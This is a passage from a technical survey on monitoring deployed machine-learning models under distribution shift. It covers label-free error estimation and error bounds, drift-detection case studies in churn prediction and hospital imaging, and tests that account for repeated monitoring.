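The opposite case is a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as with the new virus at the clinic. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an extreme version, in which the two labels swap probabilities for every input. In the binary example, the share of ones would stay at 60% while the error rate rose from 20% to 80%.

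### Changed customers or a failed join

In the churn example from an October 2026 study by Leest and colleagues, recorded listening activity could fall because customers had lost interest or because a table join had failed. When the join fails, the software can't match some customers to their listening records, and the pipeline fills in zeros. The study separates the population, which determines how much customers actually listen and whether they leave, from the data pipeline, which turns that behaviour into the values the model receives.

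The two causes can have very different effects on the error rate. Suppose 10% of customers are inactive and 60% of those leave, compared with 5% of active customers. The model predicts that inactive customers will leave and active ones will stay, which gives an error rate of 8.5%. Then the share of customers with zero recorded activity jumps to 55%. If the additional customers really have stopped listening, and inactive customers leave as often as before, the error rate rises to about 24%. If instead the join has failed for half of the active customers, the error rate rises to 49%, because the model predicts that those customers will leave and 95% of them stay.

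Leest and colleagues tested two existing ways to estimate performance without new labels. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new inputs, treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, which pairs new records with labelled ones and carries the labels over, treats the shift as a change in how the pipeline records people.

To simulate a change in customers, they oversampled people with low activity. To simulate the failed join, they set activity to zero for a random half of the records. They measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The figures are average errors over 30 draws. The baseline is to assume that performance hasn't changed.

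| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both together | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well when its assumption about the cause was right, but when that assumption was wrong, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed. Assuming no change also beat both estimators when both causes were present, perhaps because their effects on the F1 score partly cancelled out.

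### Reproducing the shift to estimate a repair's value

The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose uses information that the inputs lack. Many pipelines log whether each join succeeded, how old a stored table was, or which version of the software computed a value. With these logs, the operator can reproduce the shift on labelled reference data. If customers' ages have started to go missing, for example, the test has four steps:

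1. Use the logs to find how often the fault occurs, say in 60% of new records.
2. Delete ages from the labelled records at the same rate, and fill the gaps with the same default value as the live system.
3. Weight the labelled customers so that they match the new ones on variables the fault hasn't touched, such as country and listening activity.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

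This gives an estimate of the model's current performance. To find out what a repair would gain, the operator runs the test again with one fault removed. Let $V(G, M)$ be the model's performance with population $G$ and pipeline $M$. If $G_E$ and $M_E$ are the current ones, and $M_E[j \leftarrow R]$ is the current pipeline with part $j$ restored to its state in the reference data, the repair gain is

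$$\tau_j = V(G_E, M_E[j \leftarrow R]) - V(G_E, M_E).$$

Both terms use the current population because the value of a repair depends on that population. In the invented example, repairing the join cuts the error rate by about 40 points, from 49% to 8.5%. If half of all customers had meanwhile become truly inactive, the same repair would cut the error rate by only 22.5 points, from 45% to 22.5%.

Leest and colleagues tested the remedy on twelve public tabular datasets and on data about churn, trip durations and loan defaults. The differences between populations were real, but the pipeline faults were simulated. When values were missing from the churn data, the combined test's estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting, 15.7 for optimal transport and 11.2 for assuming no change.

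The combined test did best in most comparisons, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values. Accounting for the current population reduced the average error for repair gains in every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure.

They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring the churn model with five faults. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how the pipeline coded payment methods mattered more. In week 9, the combined test correctly identified the most valuable repair, which was to fix the units in which the pipeline recorded money. A version of the test that ignored the change in population estimated that repair's gain as slightly below zero. By week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score, because the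 loss of recall outweighed the improvement in precision.

The test failed in week 8, when it missed a sharp fall in performance that none of the simulated faults had caused. The churn rate had nearly doubled since the previous week, and Leest and colleagues did not establish why. Their weighting assumes that customers who match on the compared variables behave as such customers did before, and Garg and colleagues showed that this kind of assumption is unavoidable. The logs reduce what the operator has to assume about the pipeline, but they don't record changes in customers' intentions.

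Leest and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in practice. In the main comparisons, they gave the method the exact set of faults present. When they later hid some of the faults, the estimates became worse but remained useful. They didn't test what happens when an operator blames the wrong fault.

### A hospital's pipeline and its patients

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) made a similar separation with a real hospital pipeline. It followed a model at University of Michigan Health that predicts infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium. The model's developers had tested it on data from a research warehouse, which typically receives records between a day and a week late. The live system needed fresher records and took many of them from a different pipeline. After a year of live predictions, which clinicians didn't see, the researchers reran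 the model on warehouse data for the same patients.

| Data | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, from the warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, from the warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, from the live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Only the time period changes between the first two rows, and only the pipeline changes between the last two. The live pipeline accounts for the whole decline in AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and nearly all of its deterioration came with time.

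The finding about AUROC is weak evidence, because only 188 of the 26,864 hospital stays in the live year involved an infection, and the 95% confidence interval for the total decline of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056. A test on the first half of that year is more useful to an engineer. Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing patients' medication histories raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while replacing most other groups made little or no difference. They had the true labels by then, so they could directly measure how much a repair would improve the AUROC.

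### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital data abruptly enough to test whether an obvious shift does harm. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. The monitor used an MMD test to compare samples of 500 images from different periods, based on compressed versions of the images and the classifier's outputs.

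The monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC stayed fairly stable. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. For an operator concerned about mistakes, the result also means that a real and medically important change in the inputs can set off an alarm without a visible loss of performance.

This evidence is not enough to call the shift harmless, for two reasons. First, an algorithm produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels and hide a real decline in performance. Second, averages can hide losses on individual conditions. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

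The size of the shift needed to trigger an alarm didn't correspond to harm either. In samples of 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 or over. The average AUROC was fairly stable under most of these artificial shifts.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, removed the doubt about labels by constructing a shift that couldn't do harm. The last layer of a neural network computes its outputs from the features $h$ as $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. If $\delta$ is a change in the features for which $W\delta = 0$, then

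$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b,$$

and every output stays the same. The two public X-ray networks that they studied have 1,024 features but only 18 outputs, so there are many such directions.

They moved the features of 2,000 X-rays in one of these directions, by three different amounts in each of two networks. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm all six times, while the same test on the logits never did. The outputs before and after each shift agreed to 13 decimal places. Measured by MMD, these harmless shifts were as large as many of the shifts caused by ordinary changes to the images.

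Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the logit monitor in 52%. The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was measured, so the results don't support monitoring only the outputs. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score worsened, but the shift in the features better predicted losses in AUROC and F1 score.

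On these X-rays, both networks fell short of the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. Two other networks with better scores gave the same result for harmless shifts. The alterations were artificial, so the 97% and 52% aren't estimates of how often such alarms would occur in a hospital.

Other hospital alarms have accompanied real drops in model performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues examined a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, their monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected changes in how often two other blood tests were done. The model's performance fell for several groups of patients, including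 those with respiratory disease, for whom AUROC dropped by 0.12.

In the same study, whether a shift was detected depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data revealed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Subasri and colleagues chose most of their cases because they already knew something had changed, so the study can't show what share of unexplained alarms would turn out to be harmful.

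### Are real shifts predictable enough?

In the impossibility argument, $P(Y \mid X)$ can change in any way, but real changes may be more constrained. If small changes in the inputs usually come with small changes in $P(Y \mid X)$, then the size of an alarm does carry information about risk. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues for this view, proposing that the strength of the observed covariate shift can bound the unseen change in $P(Y \mid X)$. It uses that bound to predict how well an effect measured in one population will carry over to another.

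A bound of this kind would help in the binary example. Suppose past experience shows that the probability of a positive label, for ones and for zeros, never moves by more than 5 points. The error rate must then lie within 5 points of the covariate-shift estimate, between 17.5% and 27.5%. This range is far narrower than 0% to 100%, but it still includes the original 20%, so the operator can't tell whether the model has become better or worse. The bound also rules out the label-shift case, in which the two probabilities move by 19 and 29 points. An operator who relied on the bound in that case would get a range that excludes the true error rate of 13.3%.

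Garg and colleagues' experiments partly support the objection. Their method, which estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence, gave estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes. The shifts in these benchmarks evidently have enough in common for one method to handle many of them. But they stress that the method must fail on some shifts. They also found that methods of another kind, which learn from labelled examples how accuracy falls as the inputs move away from the source data, failed on a real shift.

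How orderly shifts are probably depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places in tabular data, explains why images may be a favourable case. People tend to give the same picture the same label wherever it comes from, so most of the change is in the inputs. Tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome. For example, two regions may contain people with the same recorded age, occupation and education but different incomes, because the table omits local wages. $P(Y \mid X)$ then differs between the regions, and the source data may reveal little about how.

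The objection is therefore strongest where an operator has labelled examples of earlier shifts of the same kind, or good reason to think that the relationship between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, is stable. Many image classifiers meet the second condition. Models of churn, loan default and card fraud mostly use tabular data, and fraudsters have an incentive to make new frauds look like ordinary payments. In those applications, labels arrive late and the assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable is hardest to defend.

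## Estimating and bounding error without labels

No method can recover the target error rate under every kind of shift, but many can when an assumption about the shift holds. Some methods estimate the error rate, and others give a ceiling it shouldn't exceed. To use either kind, an operator has to know which assumption it relies on and how misleading the result can be if that assumption fails.

### From a distance to a limit on risk

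The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For discrete inputs and labels, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P_S, P_T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} |p_T(x,y) - p_S(x,y)|.$$

This distance limits the change in risk for any loss between 0 and 1. The change is

$$R_T - R_S = \sum_{x,y} \big[p_T(x,y) - p_S(x,y)\big]\, \ell(f(x), y),$$

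which is largest if the loss is 1 for every pair of input and label that has become more common and 0 for every pair that has become rarer. The sum then equals the total variation distance. The same reasoning applies to a fall in risk, so $|R_T - R_S| \leq \text{TV}(P_S, P_T)$.

In the binary example from the previous section, the model's source error rate was 20%, and the share of ones rose from 60% to 80% under both covariate and label shift. The table adds the extreme concept shift in which the two labels swap probabilities.

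| Shift | Distance between inputs | Distance between inputs and labels together | Error rates that the bound allows | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% to 40% | 22.5% |
| Label shift | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0% to 53% | 13.3% |
| Swapped labels | 0 | 0.60 | 0% to 80% | 80% |

An operator without labels can estimate only the first distance. To see when that is enough, let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ on each distribution. The change in risk splits into two parts:

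$$R_T - R_S = \sum_x \big[p_T(x) - p_S(x)\big]\, r_S(x) + \sum_x p_T(x)\,\big[r_T(x) - r_S(x)\big].$$

The distance between the inputs limits the first sum. The second depends on how $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, so it is zero under covariate shift. With swapped labels, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole rise of 60 points.

Even under covariate shift, the bound is usually loose, because it allows for a model that is always wrong on the inputs that have become more common and always right on those that have become rarer. In the example, the model is wrong on 25% of ones and 12.5% of zeros, so moving 20% of inputs from zeros to ones adds 2.5 points to the error rate, while the bound allows for 20.

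With images, the total variation (TV) distance is often close to its maximum of 1. Given equal numbers of old and new inputs, the best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of $(1 + \text{TV})/2$, so if some classifier can tell photographs from two cameras apart 98% of the time, the distance is at least 0.96. For a model with a 4% error rate on the old camera, the bound then rules out no error rate on the new one, even if the only difference is a slight tint.

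### The classical domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of how to use a model trained on one distribution on another. Its classical bound, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, replaces total variation with a distance that counts only differences relevant to a chosen set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on a network's features. Let $D_S(h, h')$ and $D_T(h, h')$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers disagree. For a model $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

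$$R_T(f) \leq R_S(f) + \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|D_T(h, h') - D_S(h, h')\big| + \lambda,$$

where

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_S(h) + R_T(h)\big].$$

The proof compares $f$ with $h^*$, the classifier that has the lowest combined error on the two distributions. If $f$ is wrong about a target input, either $f$ disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most the middle term. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

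The operator can estimate the source risk from labelled source data and, in principle, the middle term from unlabelled inputs. Only $\lambda$ requires target labels. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that if $\lambda$ is high, no classifier trained on the source can be expected to do well on the target. For example, if the two labels swap probabilities between source and target, every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound holds but is useless. An operator who sets $\lambda$ to zero because it can't be measured is assuming that some classifier in the set makes no errors on either distribution.

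The middle term is also hard to compute, because it requires a search over all pairs of classifiers, and the resulting bound is usually vacuous, as Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. In their example, the task is to separate squares from circles, and the target shapes all lie in a different part of the plane from the source shapes. Classifiers that can separate the two regions push this term to its maximum, whether or not the shift affects the model. The bound also has to hold for every classifier in the set, although the operator cares about only one.

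*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark* (2026) tightens a related bound by eliminating an additional term, using a measure that depends only on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. A model does well on this measure if its disagreement with every candidate classifier on the target inputs is at most that candidate's source error plus a small margin. By the triangle inequality, such a model's target error is at most $\lambda$ plus the margin, but $\lambda$ is still unknown.

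### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates the target risk under covariate shift by reweighting labelled source cases. The weight of an input is the ratio of its frequencies on the two distributions,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

and the estimate is the weighted average of the losses on $n$ labelled source cases:

$$\hat{R}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

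In the binary example, ones get a weight of $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$ and zeros a weight of $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Wrongly classified ones make up 15% of source cases and wrongly classified zeros 5%, so the estimate is $1.33 \times 15\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\%$. This is exactly right if the cause was covariate shift, but 9 points too high if it was label shift.

With many variables, the operator can't count how often each input occurs but can get the weights from a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs and gives an input a 75% probability of being new, the weight is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. Leest and colleagues mention the alternative of computing weights only for groups of inputs that matter to the model's loss.

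The method fails if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because there are no labelled cases to weight. It is also unreliable when inputs that are common in the target are rare in the source. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. Among 1,000 labelled source cases, about ten are of this kind, and each gets a weight of 50. One more mistake among those ten raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

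### Correcting for label shift with the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the operator needs one weight per class instead of one per input:

$$w_y = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

The target frequencies are unknown, but the model's predictions reveal them. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source cases for which the model predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of target inputs for which it predicts class $i$. Under label shift, the model predicts each class equally often for cases of a given true class on both distributions, so

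$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, w_j.$$

This is a system of linear equations with one equation per class. The operator estimates $C$ from labelled source data and $\mu$ by counting predictions in deployment, then solves for the weights. At the clinic, 16% of source patients had flu and a flu prediction, 8% had a flu prediction without flu, 4% had flu that the model missed, and 72% had neither. In the bad winter, the model predicted flu for 38% of patients. The equations are

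$$0.16\,w_{\text{flu}} + 0.08\,w_{\text{other}} = 0.38,$$
$$0.04\,w_{\text{flu}} + 0.72\,w_{\text{other}} = 0.62,$$

and the solution is $w_{\text{flu}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{other}} = 0.75$. Flu has become twice as common. Weighting the two kinds of source error in the same way gives $2 \times 4\% + 0.75 \times 8\% = 14\%$, the true error rate for that winter.

A weak classifier makes the solution unstable. With the clinic's model, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of flu predictions shifts the estimated share of patients with flu by about 1.4 points. If the model predicted flu for 55% of flu patients and 45% of others, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

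Several methods try to reduce this instability. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of finding the weights, using them to estimate how far a model's probabilities were from the observed frequencies. In a test on CIFAR-100, a version of the confusion-matrix method with a penalty on extreme weights gave the best results. Across the experiments, weights computed from the true labels gave better estimates, so errors in the estimated weights were still a significant source of error.

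Another method in that comparison starts from a guess at the new class frequencies, adjusts every predicted probability to match the guess, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, it needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of flu are flu. Calibration also matters in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which works from a classifier's probabilities and also assumes that $P(X \mid Y)$ is stable.

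When that assumption fails, the estimated error rate can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose a new flu strain causes a fever in only 50% of patients instead of 80%, while 20% of patients still have flu. The share of patients with a fever falls from 24% to 18%. Under the method's assumption, this means that only about 11% of patients have flu, which gives an estimated error rate of 11%, slightly better than the original 12%. The true error rate is 18%, because the model now misses half of all flu cases. The method also fails when new classes appear, because its equations have no weight for a disease that wasn't in the source data.

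### Average thresholded confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues proposed, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the model's confidence and doesn't require the operator to name the type of shift. It has two steps. First, the operator finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of source inputs with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate on the source. Then the operator counts the share of target inputs below the same threshold, which is the estimated target error rate:

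$$\hat{R}_T = P_T\big(s(f(X)) < t\big).$$

Here $s$ is a confidence score, such as the maximum softmax probability. Suppose a model classifies ten labelled source inputs and gets two wrong, so its error rate is 20%. It then classifies ten unlabelled target inputs.

| Inputs | Confidence, from highest to lowest | Below 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 | 2 of 10 |
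| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.64, 0.57, 0.51 | 4 of 10 |

Two source inputs have confidence below 0.68, matching the number of source errors, so ATC uses 0.68 as the threshold. Four of the ten target inputs fall below it, so the estimated target error rate is 40%. The two source inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong. If the errors were at 0.86 and 0.55, the threshold would still be 0.68, because ATC only matches the number of inputs below the threshold to the number of errors.

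Average confidence, a simpler estimator, takes the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy. The target mean is 0.757, so the estimated error rate is 24%. On the source, it gives 17% instead of the true 20%, a sign that the model is overconfident. ATC corrects for overconfidence by setting its threshold on labelled data. Ten inputs are far too few in practice, because any threshold between 0.62 and 0.74 matches the source error rate, and the target estimate varies from 20% to 50% across that range.

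Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets with known target labels. They first rescaled the model's confidence on source data, which improved most of the estimates. The figures below are the average gaps between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For these figures, ATC used entropy as its score, and importance weighting grouped inputs with similar confidence. The disagreement method estimated the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models differed.

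| Target data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

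Nonliving-26 is a set of 26 broad classes of object. In the last row, the target images show kinds of object that belong to known classes but were missing from the training data. This kind of shift could easily occur in deployment, and an estimate that is wrong by 18 points on average is too inaccurate to check a tolerance of 3 points.

ATC works only if the share of inputs below its confidence threshold still matches the error rate after the shift, and nothing in the model's training ensures this. Garg and colleagues studied when this holds, using a simple model with one feature that always predicts the label and another that is merely correlated with it. In that model, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the correlation changes, but overestimates it if the inputs also move closer to the boundary between the classes.

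### Disagreement discrepancy

An estimate that is accurate on average may still be too optimistic for a particular deployment. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore tried to find a ceiling on the error rate that holds for nearly every shift but is tight enough to be useful. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy between the model $f$ and a critic $h$ is

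$$\Delta(f, h) = D_T(f, h) - D_S(f, h).$$

If the critic were the true labelling rule, disagreement with it would be error, and $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in the model's error rate. The operator doesn't know the true rule. But that rule wasn't chosen to make this particular model look bad, whereas the critic was. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is therefore at least as large as that of the true rule. It follows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

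$$R_T(f) \leq \hat{R}_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f, h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\, n_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target inputs, and hats mark estimates from those samples. The last term allows for sampling error. The procedure is:

1. Compute the deployed network's features or logits for labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs.
2. Train a linear critic on them to copy the model's predictions on the source and choose other classes on the target.
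3. Measure how often the critic and the model disagree on source and target inputs held back from the critic's training.
4. Add the discrepancy and the sampling allowance to the model's source error rate.

Suppose a model has a source error rate of 8%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 5,000 inputs on each side and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is about 5 points, so the ceiling is $8 + 22 + 5 = 35\%$. Some target sets in the experiments had as few as 68 images, for which the allowance alone is about 19 points.

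If a simple rule fits the source data but disagrees with the model on much of the target data, the operator can't rule out a high error rate. If a critic trained to find such a rule can't find one, the error rate could be high only if the true labels follow a more complicated rule. This reasoning gives a less pessimistic bound than the classical one, which allows for the worst pair of classifiers.

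The "almost" in the paper's title matters because, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The theorem therefore can't provide independent evidence that the ceiling is right. They also use one labelling rule for both distributions, and Mishra and Liu show that without this restriction, $\lambda$ reappears in the bound. A concept shift on inputs that both distributions share can therefore make the ceiling too low.

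The experiments covered 11 image datasets, including object photographs, satellite images and medical images, with several training methods. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and true error rates, and how often the true error rate was at or below the prediction. The bounds used $\delta = 0.01$, so they should have held at least 99% of the time. Adversarial features come from training methods that make source and target inputs hard to tell apart.

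| Method | Other features: average gap | Other features: prediction held | Adversarial features: average gap | Adversarial features: prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 10.8 points | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% | 9.4 points | 75% |
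| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% | 6.4 points | 42% |

ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error only 30% of the time. ATC isn't meant to give an upper bound, but an estimator that was too high as often as too low would have reached about half, so ATC tends to underestimate error. An operator could add a safety margin, and Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by choosing the margin on all but one dataset and applying it to the one left out. The adjusted estimates were high enough somewhat less often than intended, and their average gap from the true error was larger than the critic's.

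The failures on adversarial features occur because training removes the differences between source and target data. The critic needs those differences to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. Without them, the discrepancy is small even if the model makes many mistakes.

### Tighter ceilings and better critics

Mishra and Liu tried to tighten the upper bound on error. The critic is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, and these goals conflict where the two sets of inputs overlap. Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that resemble the source. This assumes that the model does no worse on those target inputs than on similar source inputs.

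In their comparison, with features from non-adversarial training and a critic on the logits, the average gap fell from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the share of ceilings that held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. With $\delta = 0.01$, no more than 1% should have failed, so the tighter version did not meet its stated reliability. Mishra and Liu suspect that it sometimes overestimates the overlap, which makes the critic agree with the model too often.

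Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a fault in how the critic is trained. Gradient methods can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg used a smooth loss instead. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, minimising this loss can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data. When that happens, the error ceiling looks tight only because the critic is too weak. The same fault affects a loss that others had used to train critics as alarms for harmful shift.

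To disagree with the model, a critic only has to prefer some other class. The original loss compares the score of the model's chosen class with the average score of all the others, which imposes more than that. The replacement is

$$\ell_{\text{dis}} = -\log(1 - p_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for the class that the model chose. It pushes that probability down and leaves the critic free to divide the rest in any way.

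The new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. It also made the ceilings more reliable for most values of $\delta$. But when $\delta$ was small, the ceilings failed more often than allowed with either loss, whereas the original paper found that failures stayed within the allowed rate. This matters because an operator who wants a dependable ceiling will choose a small $\delta$.

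### Radar detectors on a changing sea

A test on radar data shows how badly importance weighting and ATC can do outside the standard image benchmarks. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that find objects at sea from radar echoes. Waves also reflect radar, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, change with the weather. The data came from a radar in Yantai, China, which recorded buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022. The researchers added echoes from a simulated target.

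One study used 71 recordings, each about a minute long. It trained eight detectors, each on a different recording, and tested every detector on the other 70, which gave 560 cases. In many of these cases, error estimates based on average confidence were far too low because the detectors assigned high confidence to wrong predictions.

Zang and colleagues propose an estimator that pairs each of the detector's outputs with a label, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the source data. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, and the average mismatch in that pairing is the estimated error rate. Finding this pairing is an optimal transport problem, so they call the method probabilistic optimal transport (POT).

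Suppose half the source echoes contain a target, and a detector on a rough sea gives each of ten new echoes a 90% probability of being clutter. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%. POT has to pair five of the outputs with "target" labels, at a mismatch of 0.9 each, and the other five with "clutter" labels, at 0.1 each. Its estimate is 50%, which is correct if half the new echoes also contain a target. A second version, TPOT, counts the mismatches above a threshold set on labelled source data, much as ATC does with confidence.

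| Method | Average gap with 2 classes | Average gap with 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Importance weighting | 32.0 points | 36.0 points |
| ATC | 27.1 points | 31.4 points |
| POT | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| TPOT | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The averages weight each range of true error rates equally, so the cases in which a detector failed badly count for more than they would in an ordinary average. This is reasonable for a safety monitor, but it makes the figures for ATC hard to compare with those from the image datasets. The result is still a strong reason not to rely on a confidence-based method for a new kind of data just because it performed well on photographs.

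POT's advantage comes largely from using the class proportions, which Zang and colleagues assume are about the same in deployment as in training. The label-shift assumption is the reverse, that the proportions change and the appearance of each class doesn't. In the clinic's bad winter, POT would treat the additional flu predictions as mistakes. If the model gave each patient the source probability of flu, 67% with a fever and 5% without, POT would estimate an error rate of 22% when the true rate was 14%. A radar beside a shipping lane would have the same problem if traffic doubled.

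An operator who knows the current class proportions from another source can use them more safely to compute a lower bound on the error rate. Zang and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true class proportions. If laboratory tests showed that 20% of the clinic's patients had flu while the model predicted flu for 38%, at least 18% of its predictions would be wrong. The bound doesn't account for errors that cancel out. For example, if buoys and ships were equally common, a detector that called every buoy a ship and every ship a buoy would predict exactly the right proportions.

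## Tests that raise an alarm only when risk has risen

An error estimate or a ceiling describes a model at one moment, but operators check a monitor again and again for as long as the model runs. Suppose an operator tests every day, at the 5% level, whether the error rate has exceeded its limit. If the error rate is exactly at the limit and the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is

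$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

Pooling all the data so far makes each test more precise, but every new test is still another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a variable that equals 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The error rate stayed within that limit when they computed the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the bound had soon exceeded the true mean at least once in more than 10% of runs.

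An operator can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among all the tests. If the monitor has no planned end, the shares must shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is 5%. One such scheme gives the $i$-th test a fraction $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ of the 5%, so the first test uses a level of 3% and the thirtieth a level of 0.003%. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between consecutive tests, which share nearly all their data. In the simulation, its bounds were looser at every sample size than those of a method built for continuous monitoring.

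### Evidence as winnings from a bet

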